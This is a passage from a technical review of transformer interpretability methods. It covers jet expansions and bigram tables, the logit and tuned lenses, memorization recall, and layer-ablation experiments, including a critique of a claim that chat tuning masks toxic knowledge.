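Real blocks are nonlinear, which prevents the exact split. The ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Applied to the sum of 3 and −2, it gives 1, but applying it to each number first and then adding the results gives 3. If the embedding supplied the 3 and the first block the −2, the second block's output would therefore differ from the sum of its outputs for the two inputs separately.

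Chen and colleagues get round this with Taylor expansions, which approximate a function near a base point by its value there plus terms for its slope and higher derivatives. A jet of order k is such an expansion, cut off after the k-th derivative and treated as a function in its own right, so that one can pass it on to the next block and expand again. When a block γ receives a sum x of several parts x_i, they expand around each part and take a weighted average:

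γ(x) = Σ w_i J^k γ(x_i)(x) + remainder

The weights w_i are nonnegative and sum to 1. At order zero, the jet around x_i is γ(x_i). In the ReLU example, equal weights give ½ · 3 + ½ · 0 = 1.5, so the remainder is −0.5. A first-order jet around 3 has slope 1 and gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the expansion is exact if this jet has all the weight.

Chen and colleagues prove that networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs always have an exact first-order expansion. But the weights that make it exact depend on the input, and the exact term in the example contains both the −2 and the 3, so it no longer isolates one part. A zeroth-order expansion isolates the parts but is less accurate. A higher order doesn't guarantee a smaller remainder either, because the error depends on how far each part is from the whole sum, and the model determines that distance.

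### Two blocks, four paths

For a network with two nonlinear blocks and an embedding e, the final residual stream is

e + γ_1(e) + γ_2(e + γ_1(e))

The last term mixes two sources. Expanding γ_2 around e and around γ_1(e) at order zero replaces it with w_0 γ_2(e) + w_1 γ_2(γ_1(e)), plus a remainder. The stream then has four parts. The readout, Dec(x) = W_U Norm(x), is nonlinear too because of the normalization, so it needs a second expansion, with weights v_0 to v_3:

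| Blocks on the path | Path at order zero |
|---|---|
| None | v_0 Dec(e) |
| First only | v_1 Dec(γ_1(e)) |
| Second only | v_2 Dec(w_0 γ_2(e)) |
| Both | v_3 Dec(w_1 γ_2(γ_1(e))) |

The first row shows the direct path. Apart from the weight v_0, it is the same as the sufficiency test, so it does not measure how much the embedding adds to the logits in the running model.

Normalization discards a vector's length, so the inner weights w_0 and w_1 have almost no effect on the last two rows. The length of the vector that a block writes has almost no effect either, so a block that barely changes the stream in the running model can count as much in this expansion as one that dominates it.

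### From a path to a table

At order zero, a path that avoids attention depends only on the current token. One can therefore pass every vector in W_E through one MLP, normalize the results and multiply them by W_U. This gives a score for every pair of tokens, and a softmax turns the scores for each first token into probabilities. The computation needs no prompts, and Chen and colleagues ran it on servers without GPUs.

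Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) specify in the first version of their paper, *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, that they used the direct path and the paths through a single MLP. In a model with 32 layers, these are 33 of the roughly 4.3 billion paths that avoid attention. The paper also leaves out position vectors, which doesn't affect these tables for Llama 2 and OLMo because both models handle position inside attention.

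The tables thus usually combine the direct path with other routes. One is the shallow path through the first MLP, which holds the largest part of the bigram subnetworks in GPT-2 and Pythia. Others run through a single late MLP, which receives the bare embedding as its input. This never happens in the running model, where all the earlier layers have already added to the residual stream, so the late MLP's response to a bare embedding may be a poor guide to what it normally does.

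Chen and colleagues gave all paths equal weight in the bigram tables. They expect large remainders here, and write that the extracted paths may explain only a small fraction of the model's behaviour. They defend the tables by comparing them to Fourier analysis, where part of a signal's spectrum can be informative even if it does not reproduce the signal. This is a fair defence of using the tables to explore a model, but they don't show the direct path's share of the output.

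Chen and colleagues also applied the method to individual sentences, where it yields the logit lens as a special case. There they did check the expansion against the full model, by measuring the cosine similarity between the two sets of logits. The averages over 100 sentences mostly lay between 0.85 and 1. This is a lenient test. In one of their GPT-2 examples, the similarity is 1.000 to three decimals, yet the expansion and the model agree on the most likely next token at only one of eight positions. This is probably because the logits share a large common offset, which pushes the cosine towards 1 without affecting the probabilities.

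### OLMo's word pairs during training

Chen and colleagues extracted tables of word pairs from checkpoints of OLMo-7B over 555,000 training steps, or about 2.5 trillion tokens. Before training, the highest-scoring pairs are noise, such as "ICU" followed by "irling". By step 100,000, "at least" and "its own" are among the top three, and from about step 200,000 most of the top ten are common phrases. At the end of training, the top four pairs are "&amp" (the code for an ampersand on web pages), "its own", "their own" and "his own".

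The scores of individual pairs change in different ways during training. The score of "&amp" rises and then levels off, while that of "make sure" is still rising when training ends. "At least" reaches a very high score early and then falls. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the model sees more of the words that can follow "at". Or paths outside the table may take over part of this prediction, which would fit the view of Elhage and colleagues that the direct path supplies what other paths leave out.

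To track the table as a whole, Chen and colleagues measured what proportion of the final top 1,000 pairs were already in each checkpoint's top 1,000. This proportion grows steadily, although the loss improves little after the first 50,000 steps. It must end at 100% because every checkpoint is compared with the last one, so its growth shows that the table was still changing, but not that it was getting better.

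A second measure uses the direct path alone. For 1,000 leading pairs, it multiplies the direct path's probability of the second token by the first token's frequency in OLMo's training data, and sums the results. The total increases during training, on a scale that runs from 0.008 to 0.022. With a perfect bigram table, it would equal the proportion of the text that these pairs make up. Without knowing that proportion, we can't tell how good the direct path became, but OLMo's appears to have improved slowly, at least on these pairs, whereas Pythia's might have started out well and then deteriorated.

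### Code tuning and word endings

Tables from two models with the same vocabulary can be compared pair by pair. Chen and colleagues did this for Llama-2-7B and two versions of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. They took the top 1,000 pairs from each model and printed about every fiftieth. The highest-scoring pair is "more" followed by "than" in Llama-2-7B, and "like" followed by "wise" in the Code Llama models. Code Llama has "get" followed by "ters" at rank 150, and the version specialized in Python has "**" followed by "kwargs", a common Python expression, at rank 700.

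The lists also contain plenty of ordinary English, such as "Protest" and "s" at rank 400 in Code Llama. Chen and colleagues marked the code-related pairs by eye, and a count over the full lists would have been better evidence. Still, a pair like "**kwargs" is very unlikely to appear by chance, and such pairs support the narrower claim that the tables can help verify what a model learned in tuning.

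Most of the printed pairs are either two pieces of one word ("system" and "atically", "book" and "mark") or set phrases. None resembles "Barack" and "Obama", so the lists are evidence about spelling and idiom more than about facts. In Llama 2, the pair ranked 550th is "from" followed by a Chinese character. This may be the same kind of interference found in the tiny language model discussed earlier. Ranking pairs by score does not filter it out.

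The tables for single MLPs suggest that some of them specialize in word endings. To check this, Chen and colleagues removed each MLP and measured how the logit of the expected token changed:

| Model | MLP | Token it favours | Change in logit after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1 | -ly | −4.19 |
| OLMo-7B | 1 | else | −3.35 |
| OLMo-7B | 3 | -ing | −0.58 |
| OLMo-7B | 9 | -'t | −9.73 |
| OLMo-7B | 17 | than | −4.26 |
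| OLMo-7B | 19 | -s | −7.42 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6 | -ing | −14.61 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 | -es | −3.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 | -ing | −9.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 | -ity | −11.93 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | -ly | −9.14 |

Every change has the predicted sign, and most are large. But the changes are in single logits rather than in differences between logits, and removing an MLP might lower many logits together. Comparing the change with that of a rival token, or with the effect of removing a different MLP, would show whether it does. Removing an MLP also alters the input of every later layer. The result therefore supports the claim that these MLPs matter for these endings, but it doesn't show that the effect follows the path from the bare embedding through one MLP to the output.

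Attention heads gave much weaker results. Chen and colleagues used tables of three tokens to assign roles to four heads in OLMo's first layer, such as completing "for use" with "purposes". Removing the heads lowered the expected logits by 0.157, 0.0093, 0.0019 and 0.0001. A drop of 0.0001 changes the odds by about 0.01%. Chen and colleagues attribute the uneven effects to redundancy between components and to the paths their analysis left out.

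### Toxic word pairs before and after chat tuning

Llama-2-7B-Chat is a version of Llama-2-7B tuned with human feedback, a method that rewards the answers people prefer. To measure how much toxic knowledge the tuning left behind, Chen and colleagues compiled a set Q of token pairs with toxic meanings from a list of keywords. They then added up the probabilities that the bigram table gives to these pairs:

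M = Σ P(second token | first token), summed over the pairs in Q

They compared this toxic mass with two tests of behaviour. The first was ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark. The second used challenging prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, with short pieces of increasingly explicit context added. A separate model judged whether the continuations were toxic.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
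|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen score | 21.25 | 0.0 |
| Toxic mass | 0.03445 | 0.03377 |
| Toxic continuations, no added context | 38% | 23% |
| Toxic continuations, very mild context | 49% | 35% |
| Toxic continuations, medium context | 64% | 64% |
| Toxic continuations, hard context | 88% | 84% |

The ToxiGen score falls to zero, but the toxic mass falls by only 2%. With medium or hard context, the chat model produces toxic text about as often as the original. Chen and colleagues infer that the tuning "appears to mask rather than erase toxic knowledge". In a short talk about the paper, they say more cautiously that masking is what alignment "often looks more like".

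The conference slides, *Jet Expansions* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), give the toxic mass as 0.102 before tuning and 0.093 after, with all other figures unchanged. These values are about three times as high, and the drop is 9% instead of 2%. The slides do not explain the difference, which could come from a new keyword list or a different choice of paths. Either would mean that the index depends heavily on decisions unrelated to the model. The drop is small in both versions.

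The prompts provide the better evidence that the model can still write toxic text, since it does so in 84% of cases under hard context. However, explicit context also supplies material to imitate, and attention heads can copy words from it. The prompt results count against complete erasure, but they don't show whether the ability is stored in associations between neighbouring tokens or elsewhere.

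The toxic mass is supposed to fill this gap, but it is a weak measure. It sums probabilities rather than averaging them, so it depends on the length of the keyword list. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a table that gave every token the same probability would reach a mass of 0.03445 on a list of about 1,100 pairs. On a much shorter list, the same value would indicate real associations, though one or two pairs could account for most of it. Chen and colleagues do not report how many pairs they used.

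It is also unclear whether a well-behaved model should have a lower mass. Many toxic pairs are presumably two pieces of one offensive word, so their probability reflects whether the model can spell it. A chat model needs to recognize such words to refuse a request or explain why a message is insulting. Much hateful text consists of ordinary words that would not be on a keyword list.

Another possibility is that tuning hardly changed the relevant weights, whatever their content. A vector in Llama 2's W_E gets a training signal only when its token occurs in the tuning text, and slurs are probably rare there. If the embeddings hardly changed, nearly every pair would still be in the table, toxic or not, and we could learn nothing particular about toxicity from the result. Chen and colleagues do not measure how far the embeddings moved. They also do not report how much the mass of harmless, equally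 rare pairs changed, which would be the natural control.

The mass of pairs associated with refusals rose more clearly than the toxic mass fell. This seems to answer the objection, since it shows that chat tuning does change the table. But the tuning text contains many refusals and few toxic words, and that difference in frequency would produce the same pattern without any masking.

The bigram table also limits the conclusion because it omits every path through attention. Whether a chat model produces an insult depends on the conversation, and only attention brings earlier parts of the conversation to the current position. Tuning may have mainly changed the attention paths, either by suppressing toxic text in most contexts or by removing knowledge stored there, and the table would look much the same in both cases. Equal weights would also hide a change in how strongly an MLP writes to the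 stream, because normalization would remove it.

Chen and colleagues call their experiments mainly observational, and they ran removal tests for word endings but not for toxicity. A toxicity test could cancel the 33 paths' contributions to the toxic pairs in the chat model and rerun the hard prompts. If the toxicity rate fell well below 84% while ordinary text was unaffected, the pairs would be part of how the model produces toxic language. If the rate stayed the same, the model would have other ways to produce toxic language, most likely through attention.

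## Predictions read from early layers with the logit lens

The word pairs from Llama 2 and OLMo came from the weights alone. The logit lens instead requires running the model on text. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream after a chosen layer. If the correct word already ranks first after layer 5 of a 48-layer model, a reader might conclude that the model retrieved it early and that the other 43 layers contributed little. Part of the argument that models retrieve memorized text early relies on such readings.

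### The plain lens

Let h_l be the residual stream after layer l, and F_k what layer k adds to it. The model's real logits are

W_U Norm(h_l + Σ F_k), summed over all layers k after l

The lens sets that sum to zero:

LogitLens(h_l) = W_U Norm(h_l)

Before the first layer, this is the sufficiency test for the direct path.

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the method in 2020 with readings from GPT-2. The earliest layers gave nonsense or loose guesses, later ones gave words of the right kind, and the final answer often ranked near the top by the middle of the model. After "model with 175", for example, an early guess was "million", and the model's final prediction was a comma (the text continued with "billion"). The embedding looked like the input token, but after a single layer it was closer to the output. Easy answers could also come late. When a prompt repeated the phrase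 "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" reached the top only in the last few layers, although the model just had to copy it.

The logit lens works poorly on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even with a variant that keeps the model's last layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often the input token. GPT-2's direct path also tends to predict the input token, so these readings may mostly reflect an input embedding that is still prominent in the residual stream.

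Belrose and colleagues also measured the logit lens's bias. They averaged each vocabulary token's probability over many positions, both for the lens and for the model's output, and compared the two averages using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

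The logit lens may decode early layers incorrectly for two reasons. First, it sets the later layers' contribution to zero, which is arbitrary because those layers may add a roughly constant vector that the unembedding depends on. Second, layers encode information in different directions, and W_U fits only the final layer's encoding. A few dimensions with very large values can also appear partway through a model, as two do at layer 4 of Pythia 12B.

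### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix A_l converts one layer's representation into the form used by the last layer. *Tuned Lens*, the documentation of the accompanying software, explains that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers. Belrose and colleagues froze the model, including W_U, and trained each correction for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final prediction. They used this target instead of the true next token so that training would not reward the lens for learning information the model lacks. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better throughout.

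*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The figures are the percentage of positions where the top prediction was correct:

| State read | Plain lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After layer 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| After layer 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| After layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| After layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

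With the plain lens, the first row shows the direct path alone, which predicts the right token less than 1% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete model. Individual pairs can do much better than average. "Lincoln" after "Abraham", a pair of the same kind as "Barack" and "Obama", was the top prediction from layer 1 onward, which suggests a shallow path through the first layer. In a prompt about the speed of light, the answer "second" became the top prediction only after layer 12.

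Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched the residual stream for the directions that most affect the lens, erased each from the running model, and measured how much the output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. In Pythia 160M, they also altered the most important directions and checked whether the lens's and the model's predictions shifted the same way. Agreement was better at later layers, so the evidence for the lens is weakest at the early layers, where claims of early retrieval most depend on it.

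### Frequent words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points, had each model predict the next token, and recorded the top-ranked token at every layer. They also sorted the vocabulary by frequency, with the ten most frequent tokens making up about a quarter of the text.

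In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Later layers changed roughly 80% of the first layer's top predictions, and almost all of those outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine," in which early layers default to common tokens because little context is available, and later layers replace those tokens.

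The depth also varied with the type of word. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3-8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Part of this difference can be explained without any computation in the layers, because if the default prediction is "the", it will match the final prediction whenever that is also "the".

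A study of the unembedding suggests how a model might produce such a default. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single vector d for which softmax(W_U d) approximately reproduces how often each token occurs in the training text. It exists in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. They split the normalized final state y into λd and a remainder at right angles to it, which gives

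P(token | context) ∝ P(token)^λ × L(token)

where P(token) is the token's overall frequency and L comes from the remainder. A λ of 1 gives frequency its full weight, and a λ of 0 gives it none. On Wikipedia text, λ fell as a passage went on, but stayed high if Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens. When they switched to another article halfway through, λ jumped and then fell again. An early layer has also had little chance to gather context, so one would expect it to lean on frequency. However, Liu and colleagues measured λ only at the end of the model, and the step to early layers is an inference.

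The default could also come from the lens. If an early state held nothing that a linear map could use, training would still set b_l to shift the prediction towards frequent tokens, since that is the best constant guess. Gupta and colleagues checked for such a bias in two ways. They found that each token's average probability under the lens matched its average at the model's output. They also trained a lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers.

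Neither check rules out that the lens itself supplies frequent tokens by default. The training objective pushes the averages to match regardless of what the state contains. And if one direction raises all frequent tokens together, a lens that learns to raise "of" and "and" will tend to raise "the" too. The plain lens doesn't show the pattern. Its early predictions are mostly rare tokens, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure to decode these layers. The safest conclusion is that a linear map can get little more than token frequencies out of most early states.

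For the middle layers, they have evidence that does not depend on a lens. They took the model's hidden state from a sentiment question, with the possible answers "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. When they inserted it at an early layer, the model still chose a letter from A to D. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. In three of the four models, this change came near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama 3-8B, the tuned lens placed the change at too late a layer.

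### Facts that take several tokens

Gupta and colleagues also gave the models factual prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", and kept those they completed correctly. For every token of the answer, they recorded the first layer at which it ranked top. The average layers in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32, were roughly these:

| Token of the answer | Layer |
|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | 15 |
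| First token of a three-token answer | 27 |
| Second token of a three-token answer | 20 |
| Third token of a three-token answer | 12 |

Llama 3-8B also needed more layers for the first token of a longer answer (about 25) than for a one-token answer (about 20). Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to prepare the rest of a long answer before it can begin. But the comparison is between different answers, and names that take three tokens are probably rarer. The Pythia averages cover 1,397 prompts for one-token answers and 409 for the first token of three-token answers. When the models gave wrong answers, multi-token answers did not need more layers than one-token answers, though later tokens still generally appeared at earlier layers than the first.

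The third token is the closest case here to "Obama" after "Barack", because the tokens before it almost determine it. Predicting it still took about twelve layers on average, which is evidence against the idea that such completions usually use the direct path. The average may include some pairs that behave like "Abraham Lincoln".

In Pythia 12B, answers learned later in training also tended to settle at deeper layers. Belrose and colleagues compared the training step after which the model's top answer stopped changing with the layer after which it stopped changing. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.16 to 0.66 across all eleven multiple-choice tasks.

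### Memorized text and new text

Comparing recall with ordinary prediction requires text that a model can complete only from memory. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) used idioms like "make a mountain out of a molehill". They dropped short idioms, idioms whose last word other models could predict from a fragment, and idioms whose last word was similar in meaning to an earlier one, which left 814. GPT-2 Medium completed 364 of these correctly, and they counted those as memorized. They then applied the unembedding to each layer's state and compared the memorized idioms with the ones the model got wrong and with snippets of Wikipedia.

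Predictions of memorized endings developed in two stages. In GPT-2 Large, the right word reached the top ranks by about layer 20 of 36, while its probability stayed below 0.1. Its probability then rose steeply to a final value above 0.6. For the other texts, the final probability was around 0.2 and the two stages were much less distinct. Haviv and colleagues found the same two stages for 786 facts that GPT-2 Medium completed correctly. They concluded that models store and retrieve memorized information in early layers.

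"Early" overstates how soon these predictions appear, since layer 20 of 36 is past the midpoint, and for the facts the probability rose sharply only around layer 16 of 24. The memorized endings also started at a lower rank than the predictions for other text, averaging about 6,000th against 3,000th in GPT-2 Medium. Haviv and colleagues think the first layers promote many ordinary predictions through local patterns such as common bigrams, whereas an idiom requires the whole phrase. Their selection rules removed endings that follow from a fragment, which are the only ones the direct path could supply. The idioms are therefore evidence about when a model combines several words into a memorized phrase, but not about whether simpler memorized pairs bypass the layers.

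Haviv and colleagues also switched off most of the MLP output in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. When the first layer was affected, GPT-2 Medium changed its answer on all 100 idioms. The effect shrank rapidly over the first ten layers, and interventions in the upper layers rarely changed the answer. These results agree with their account, but damaging the first MLP also corrupts the input of every later layer.

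Later comparisons do not point to a single depth. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) applied the plain lens to models from six families. It counted a passage as memorized if a 32-token prompt made the model reproduce the next 32 tokens exactly, and as unmemorized if the model got none of them right. For both kinds of text, token probabilities rose slowly at first and then sharply in the late layers, so the late rise seems to be a general feature of how these models produce output. In the later layers, probabilities were higher for memorized tokens, often by more than 0.5. A large gap is expected because one group contains only exact reproductions and the other only complete failures. The memorized passages were also unusual text. In Pythia 1B, 75% of them were code or similarly structured material.

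Results from attention patterns are nearly the opposite of those from idioms. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) trained image-recognition networks to classify memorized passages from a language model's attention weights, then looked for the layers that distinguished each class. For passages that the model could have guessed, low layers mattered most, with a peak at layer 6. For passages it had to recall, the peak was at the last layer, 36, where the heads attended to the few tokens just before the current one. This does not refute Haviv and colleagues, because attention weights show where a head gets its information, not when the answer becomes available. But it is evidence against a general rule that recall happens early and guessing happens late.

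*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined answers that had leaked from a test into the training data of Qwen2.5-Math. The logit lens showed a leaked answer at layers 18 to 20. The answer then faded and returned when the MLP in layer 23 wrote it strongly. In the control models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, answers emerged only in the last few layers. Leaked answers became visible sooner than that, but only in the middle of the network, and the model had to write them again before they reached the output.

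### Bigrams from raw embeddings

Chang and Bergen's work on bigram subnetworks raises the main objection to early readings with a learned lens. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, to map raw embeddings to the final states of a bigram subnetwork. They then applied the unembedding and computed the same correlations with bigram surprisals as before:

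| Model | Embeddings, no map | Embeddings, linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.615 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 Small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.921 |

No layer ran in either condition. As Chang and Bergen point out, a tuned lens could therefore show an "intermediate prediction" that the model never made.

Their map had a bigram subnetwork as its target, while a tuned lens imitates the full model. But on embeddings the two targets are similar. A lens that sees only the current token t has to give the same prediction q in every context that ends in t. The q that minimizes the average KL divergence from the model's predictions p is their mean:

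q(next | t) = average of p(next | context) over all contexts ending in t

If the model's probabilities are accurate, this mean is the bigram distribution. Training on the model's own output keeps the lens from learning facts the model lacks, but the lens can still learn to predict "Obama" directly from the embedding of "Barack" when the model computes it in a different way.

The plain lens errs in the other direction, toward false negatives. Chang and Bergen expect many of these in early layers, where W_U does not fit the encoding. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of models that had memorized wrong answers to reasoning problems, used the plain lens alongside trained probes because it is untrained and so can detect only what the state already contains. A correct early answer from the plain lens is therefore stronger evidence that the state contains the answer than one from the tuned lens,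 though failing to find an answer is weaker evidence that it is absent.

Applying a tuned lens to the embedding as well gives a baseline. In the 12-layer model, its predictions were correct at 3.5% of positions before any layer had run and at 9.0% after the first layer. The lens could have produced the 3.5% from the embedding alone, but the increase more plausibly comes from the first layer.

### From availability to use

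A state can contain information that a lens can decode but the model doesn't use. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether a certain object was in a picture. They applied a tuned lens at each layer and kept only the scores for "yes" and "no". A simple classifier could use these scores to recover much about the picture that was irrelevant to the question. They stress that such tests measure whether information is available, not whether it causes the answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

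Later layers can still change the prediction after an earlier layer has ranked the correct token first. In the 12-layer model, the tuned lens ranked the correct token first at some layer for 47% of positions, but the final prediction was correct for only 39%. The later layers therefore replaced a correct answer with a wrong one at about 8% of positions, though some of those early answers were presumably default guesses that happened to be correct. Later layers can also change the probability of the top-ranked word without changing which word ranks first. In GPT-2 Large, a memorized idiom's ending had a probability below 0.1 when it reached the top ranks and above 0.6 at the end. A model that stopped at the earlier layer and sampled its next word would complete the idiom less than one time in ten.

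The reading also doesn't show whether the answer came from the embedding or from the layers' outputs, because the lens decodes their sum. Subtracting the embedding before applying the lens would show whether the answer depends on the direct path. The same ambiguity arises when researchers read a supposedly unlearned fact from an intermediate state. If the plain lens repeatedly returns the fact, the model has probably kept it, but the reading doesn't identify which weights store it.

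## What breaks when early layers are removed

Researchers test whether a model depends on a layer's output by ablating it, which means removing the output or replacing it with something uninformative, and measuring how much the predictions get worse. Reading an intermediate state cannot show this dependence. Ablating one middle layer usually does little harm to ordinary text prediction, but ablating the first layer ruins it in nearly every model tested. This damage does not show that the first layer stores much of what a model knows, or that it writes much of the output directly.

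### What to put in a component's place

Later layers always receive some vector in place of an ablated component's output, even if it is all zeros, and the measured damage depends on which vector is used. Suppose a component writes the number 11 when a text is about sport and 9 when it is not. Zero ablation replaces both with 0, a value later layers have never received from this component. They may then fail for reasons unrelated to sport, so zero ablation tends to overstate the component's importance.

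Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average. If the output varies between 9 and 11 with an average of 10, the replacement is closer to normal than zero would be, although the component may never have written exactly 10. Mean ablation can understate a component's importance because it preserves whatever the component always writes. If later layers depend on a value near 10 but hardly respond to the difference between 9 and 11, mean ablation shows almost no damage.

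Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen text. Suppose the component normally writes 11 for texts about sport and 9 for other texts. Later layers normally receive both values, but after resampling they may receive a 9 for a text about sport, which gives them wrong information rather than just removing information.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading or inconsistent information "spoofing". To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the output with the constant that does the least damage:

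a* = argmin_a E[L(M_A(x, a), M(x))]

M(x) is the full model's prediction for input x, M_A(x, a) is its prediction when component A always outputs a, and L measures the difference between the two. The search for a*, the constant that gives the lowest average L, uses gradient descent and starts from A's mean output. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a*, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

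Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by zero ablation therefore came from spoofing. As a check, they replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which keeps the rest of the input consistent. This check ranked the components more like optimal ablation did (rank correlation 0.907) than like zero ablation did (0.590).

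Like mean ablation, optimal ablation replaces a component's output with a constant, so it can understate the importance of a component that mainly supplies one.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

The best-known layer experiments use zero ablation, the method most prone to overstatement. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, and they added Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 in a 2025 revision. The models have 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Lad and colleagues either skipped one layer, so that the residual stream passed it unchanged, or swapped two adjacent layers. They then compared the predictions with the intact model's on text from the Pile, a large public dataset.

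The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, without retraining, when a middle layer was skipped or swapped. Swapping did less harm than skipping. At the first layer, both interventions were catastrophic in every model, whatever its size. The models spread their probability thinly over many tokens rather than defaulting to one. In some models, swapping the last two layers had a similar effect, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions.

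Swapping the first two layers damages the model without removing any weights, which suggests that the damage doesn't come from missing knowledge. But the swap does give the second layer raw embeddings, which it never received in training, and the first layer a stream that the second has already changed.

Belrose and colleagues had run a deletion test a year earlier in their work on the tuned lens. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other layer barely raised perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal. They note that earlier researchers had found the same in image-recognition networks with residual connections.

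Later experiments mostly agree about the first layer. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) removed layers from Llama-2-7B one at a time. Perplexity rose by less than 0.5 for 21 of the 31 layers it could test, but removing either of the first two was catastrophic. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) found that shuffling the early layers or the last two raised perplexity sharply. Running layers 4 to 29 partly in parallel, which cut the depth from 32 steps to 19, raised it by only 2.9 points.

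The middle layers seem to matter more on harder tasks. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) deleted single layers from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and tested the models on maths, coding and summarization. Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance on maths and coding. The depth of these layers differed between models, and some early layers of the Qwen model were nearly redundant. One wrong token can ruin a solution with many steps, so a layer that rarely changes the top prediction can still matter a great deal on such tasks.

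Two further experiments found sensitive layers away from the start. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested models that combine ordinary attention with components that need less compute to carry information between positions. In the Falcon model, removing the first of these lower-compute components reduced benchmark scores the most. In the Qwen model, the attention at layer 15 had the largest effect, followed by the first layer. A middle layer can evidently perform a function that its neighbours don't duplicate. In Qwen 3 32B, for instance, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found a single layer that moves most of the features from previous layers to later tokens at once.

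*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) disturbed layers in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 and measured the change in later computation instead of the loss in accuracy. Disturbing an inner band of layers had stronger effects than disturbing the outer ones. There is therefore good evidence that the first layer is special for next-token prediction, but the evidence is weaker for other measures.

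Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Heads attend mostly to close tokens, and deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Work out meaning from context | A simple classifier tells word senses apart best in the middle layers, while the logit lens is still uncertain there |
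| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress unsuitable candidates | Neurons that lower particular tokens outnumber the promoting ones, and running late layers twice makes predictions more confident |

These are averages over many tokens, so an individual prediction, such as "Obama" after "Barack", need not follow the sequence. Lad and colleagues say the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer may contribute to several stages.

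### The first layer as an extended embedding

Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding to explain why removing it does so much damage. In their account, the layer converts the token's vector from its form in W_E to the form that later layers use, and without it those layers lack usable information about which token they are processing. This fits the large rotation that Chang and Bergen measured across the first layer, and the "effective embedding" that *Copy Suppression* took from the first MLP.

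The claim that the first layer depends only on the current token is too broad. It holds for the first MLP in Pythia, which runs in parallel with the attention heads and so receives only the embedding. In GPT-2, the heads run first, so the MLP also receives what they have copied from earlier positions.
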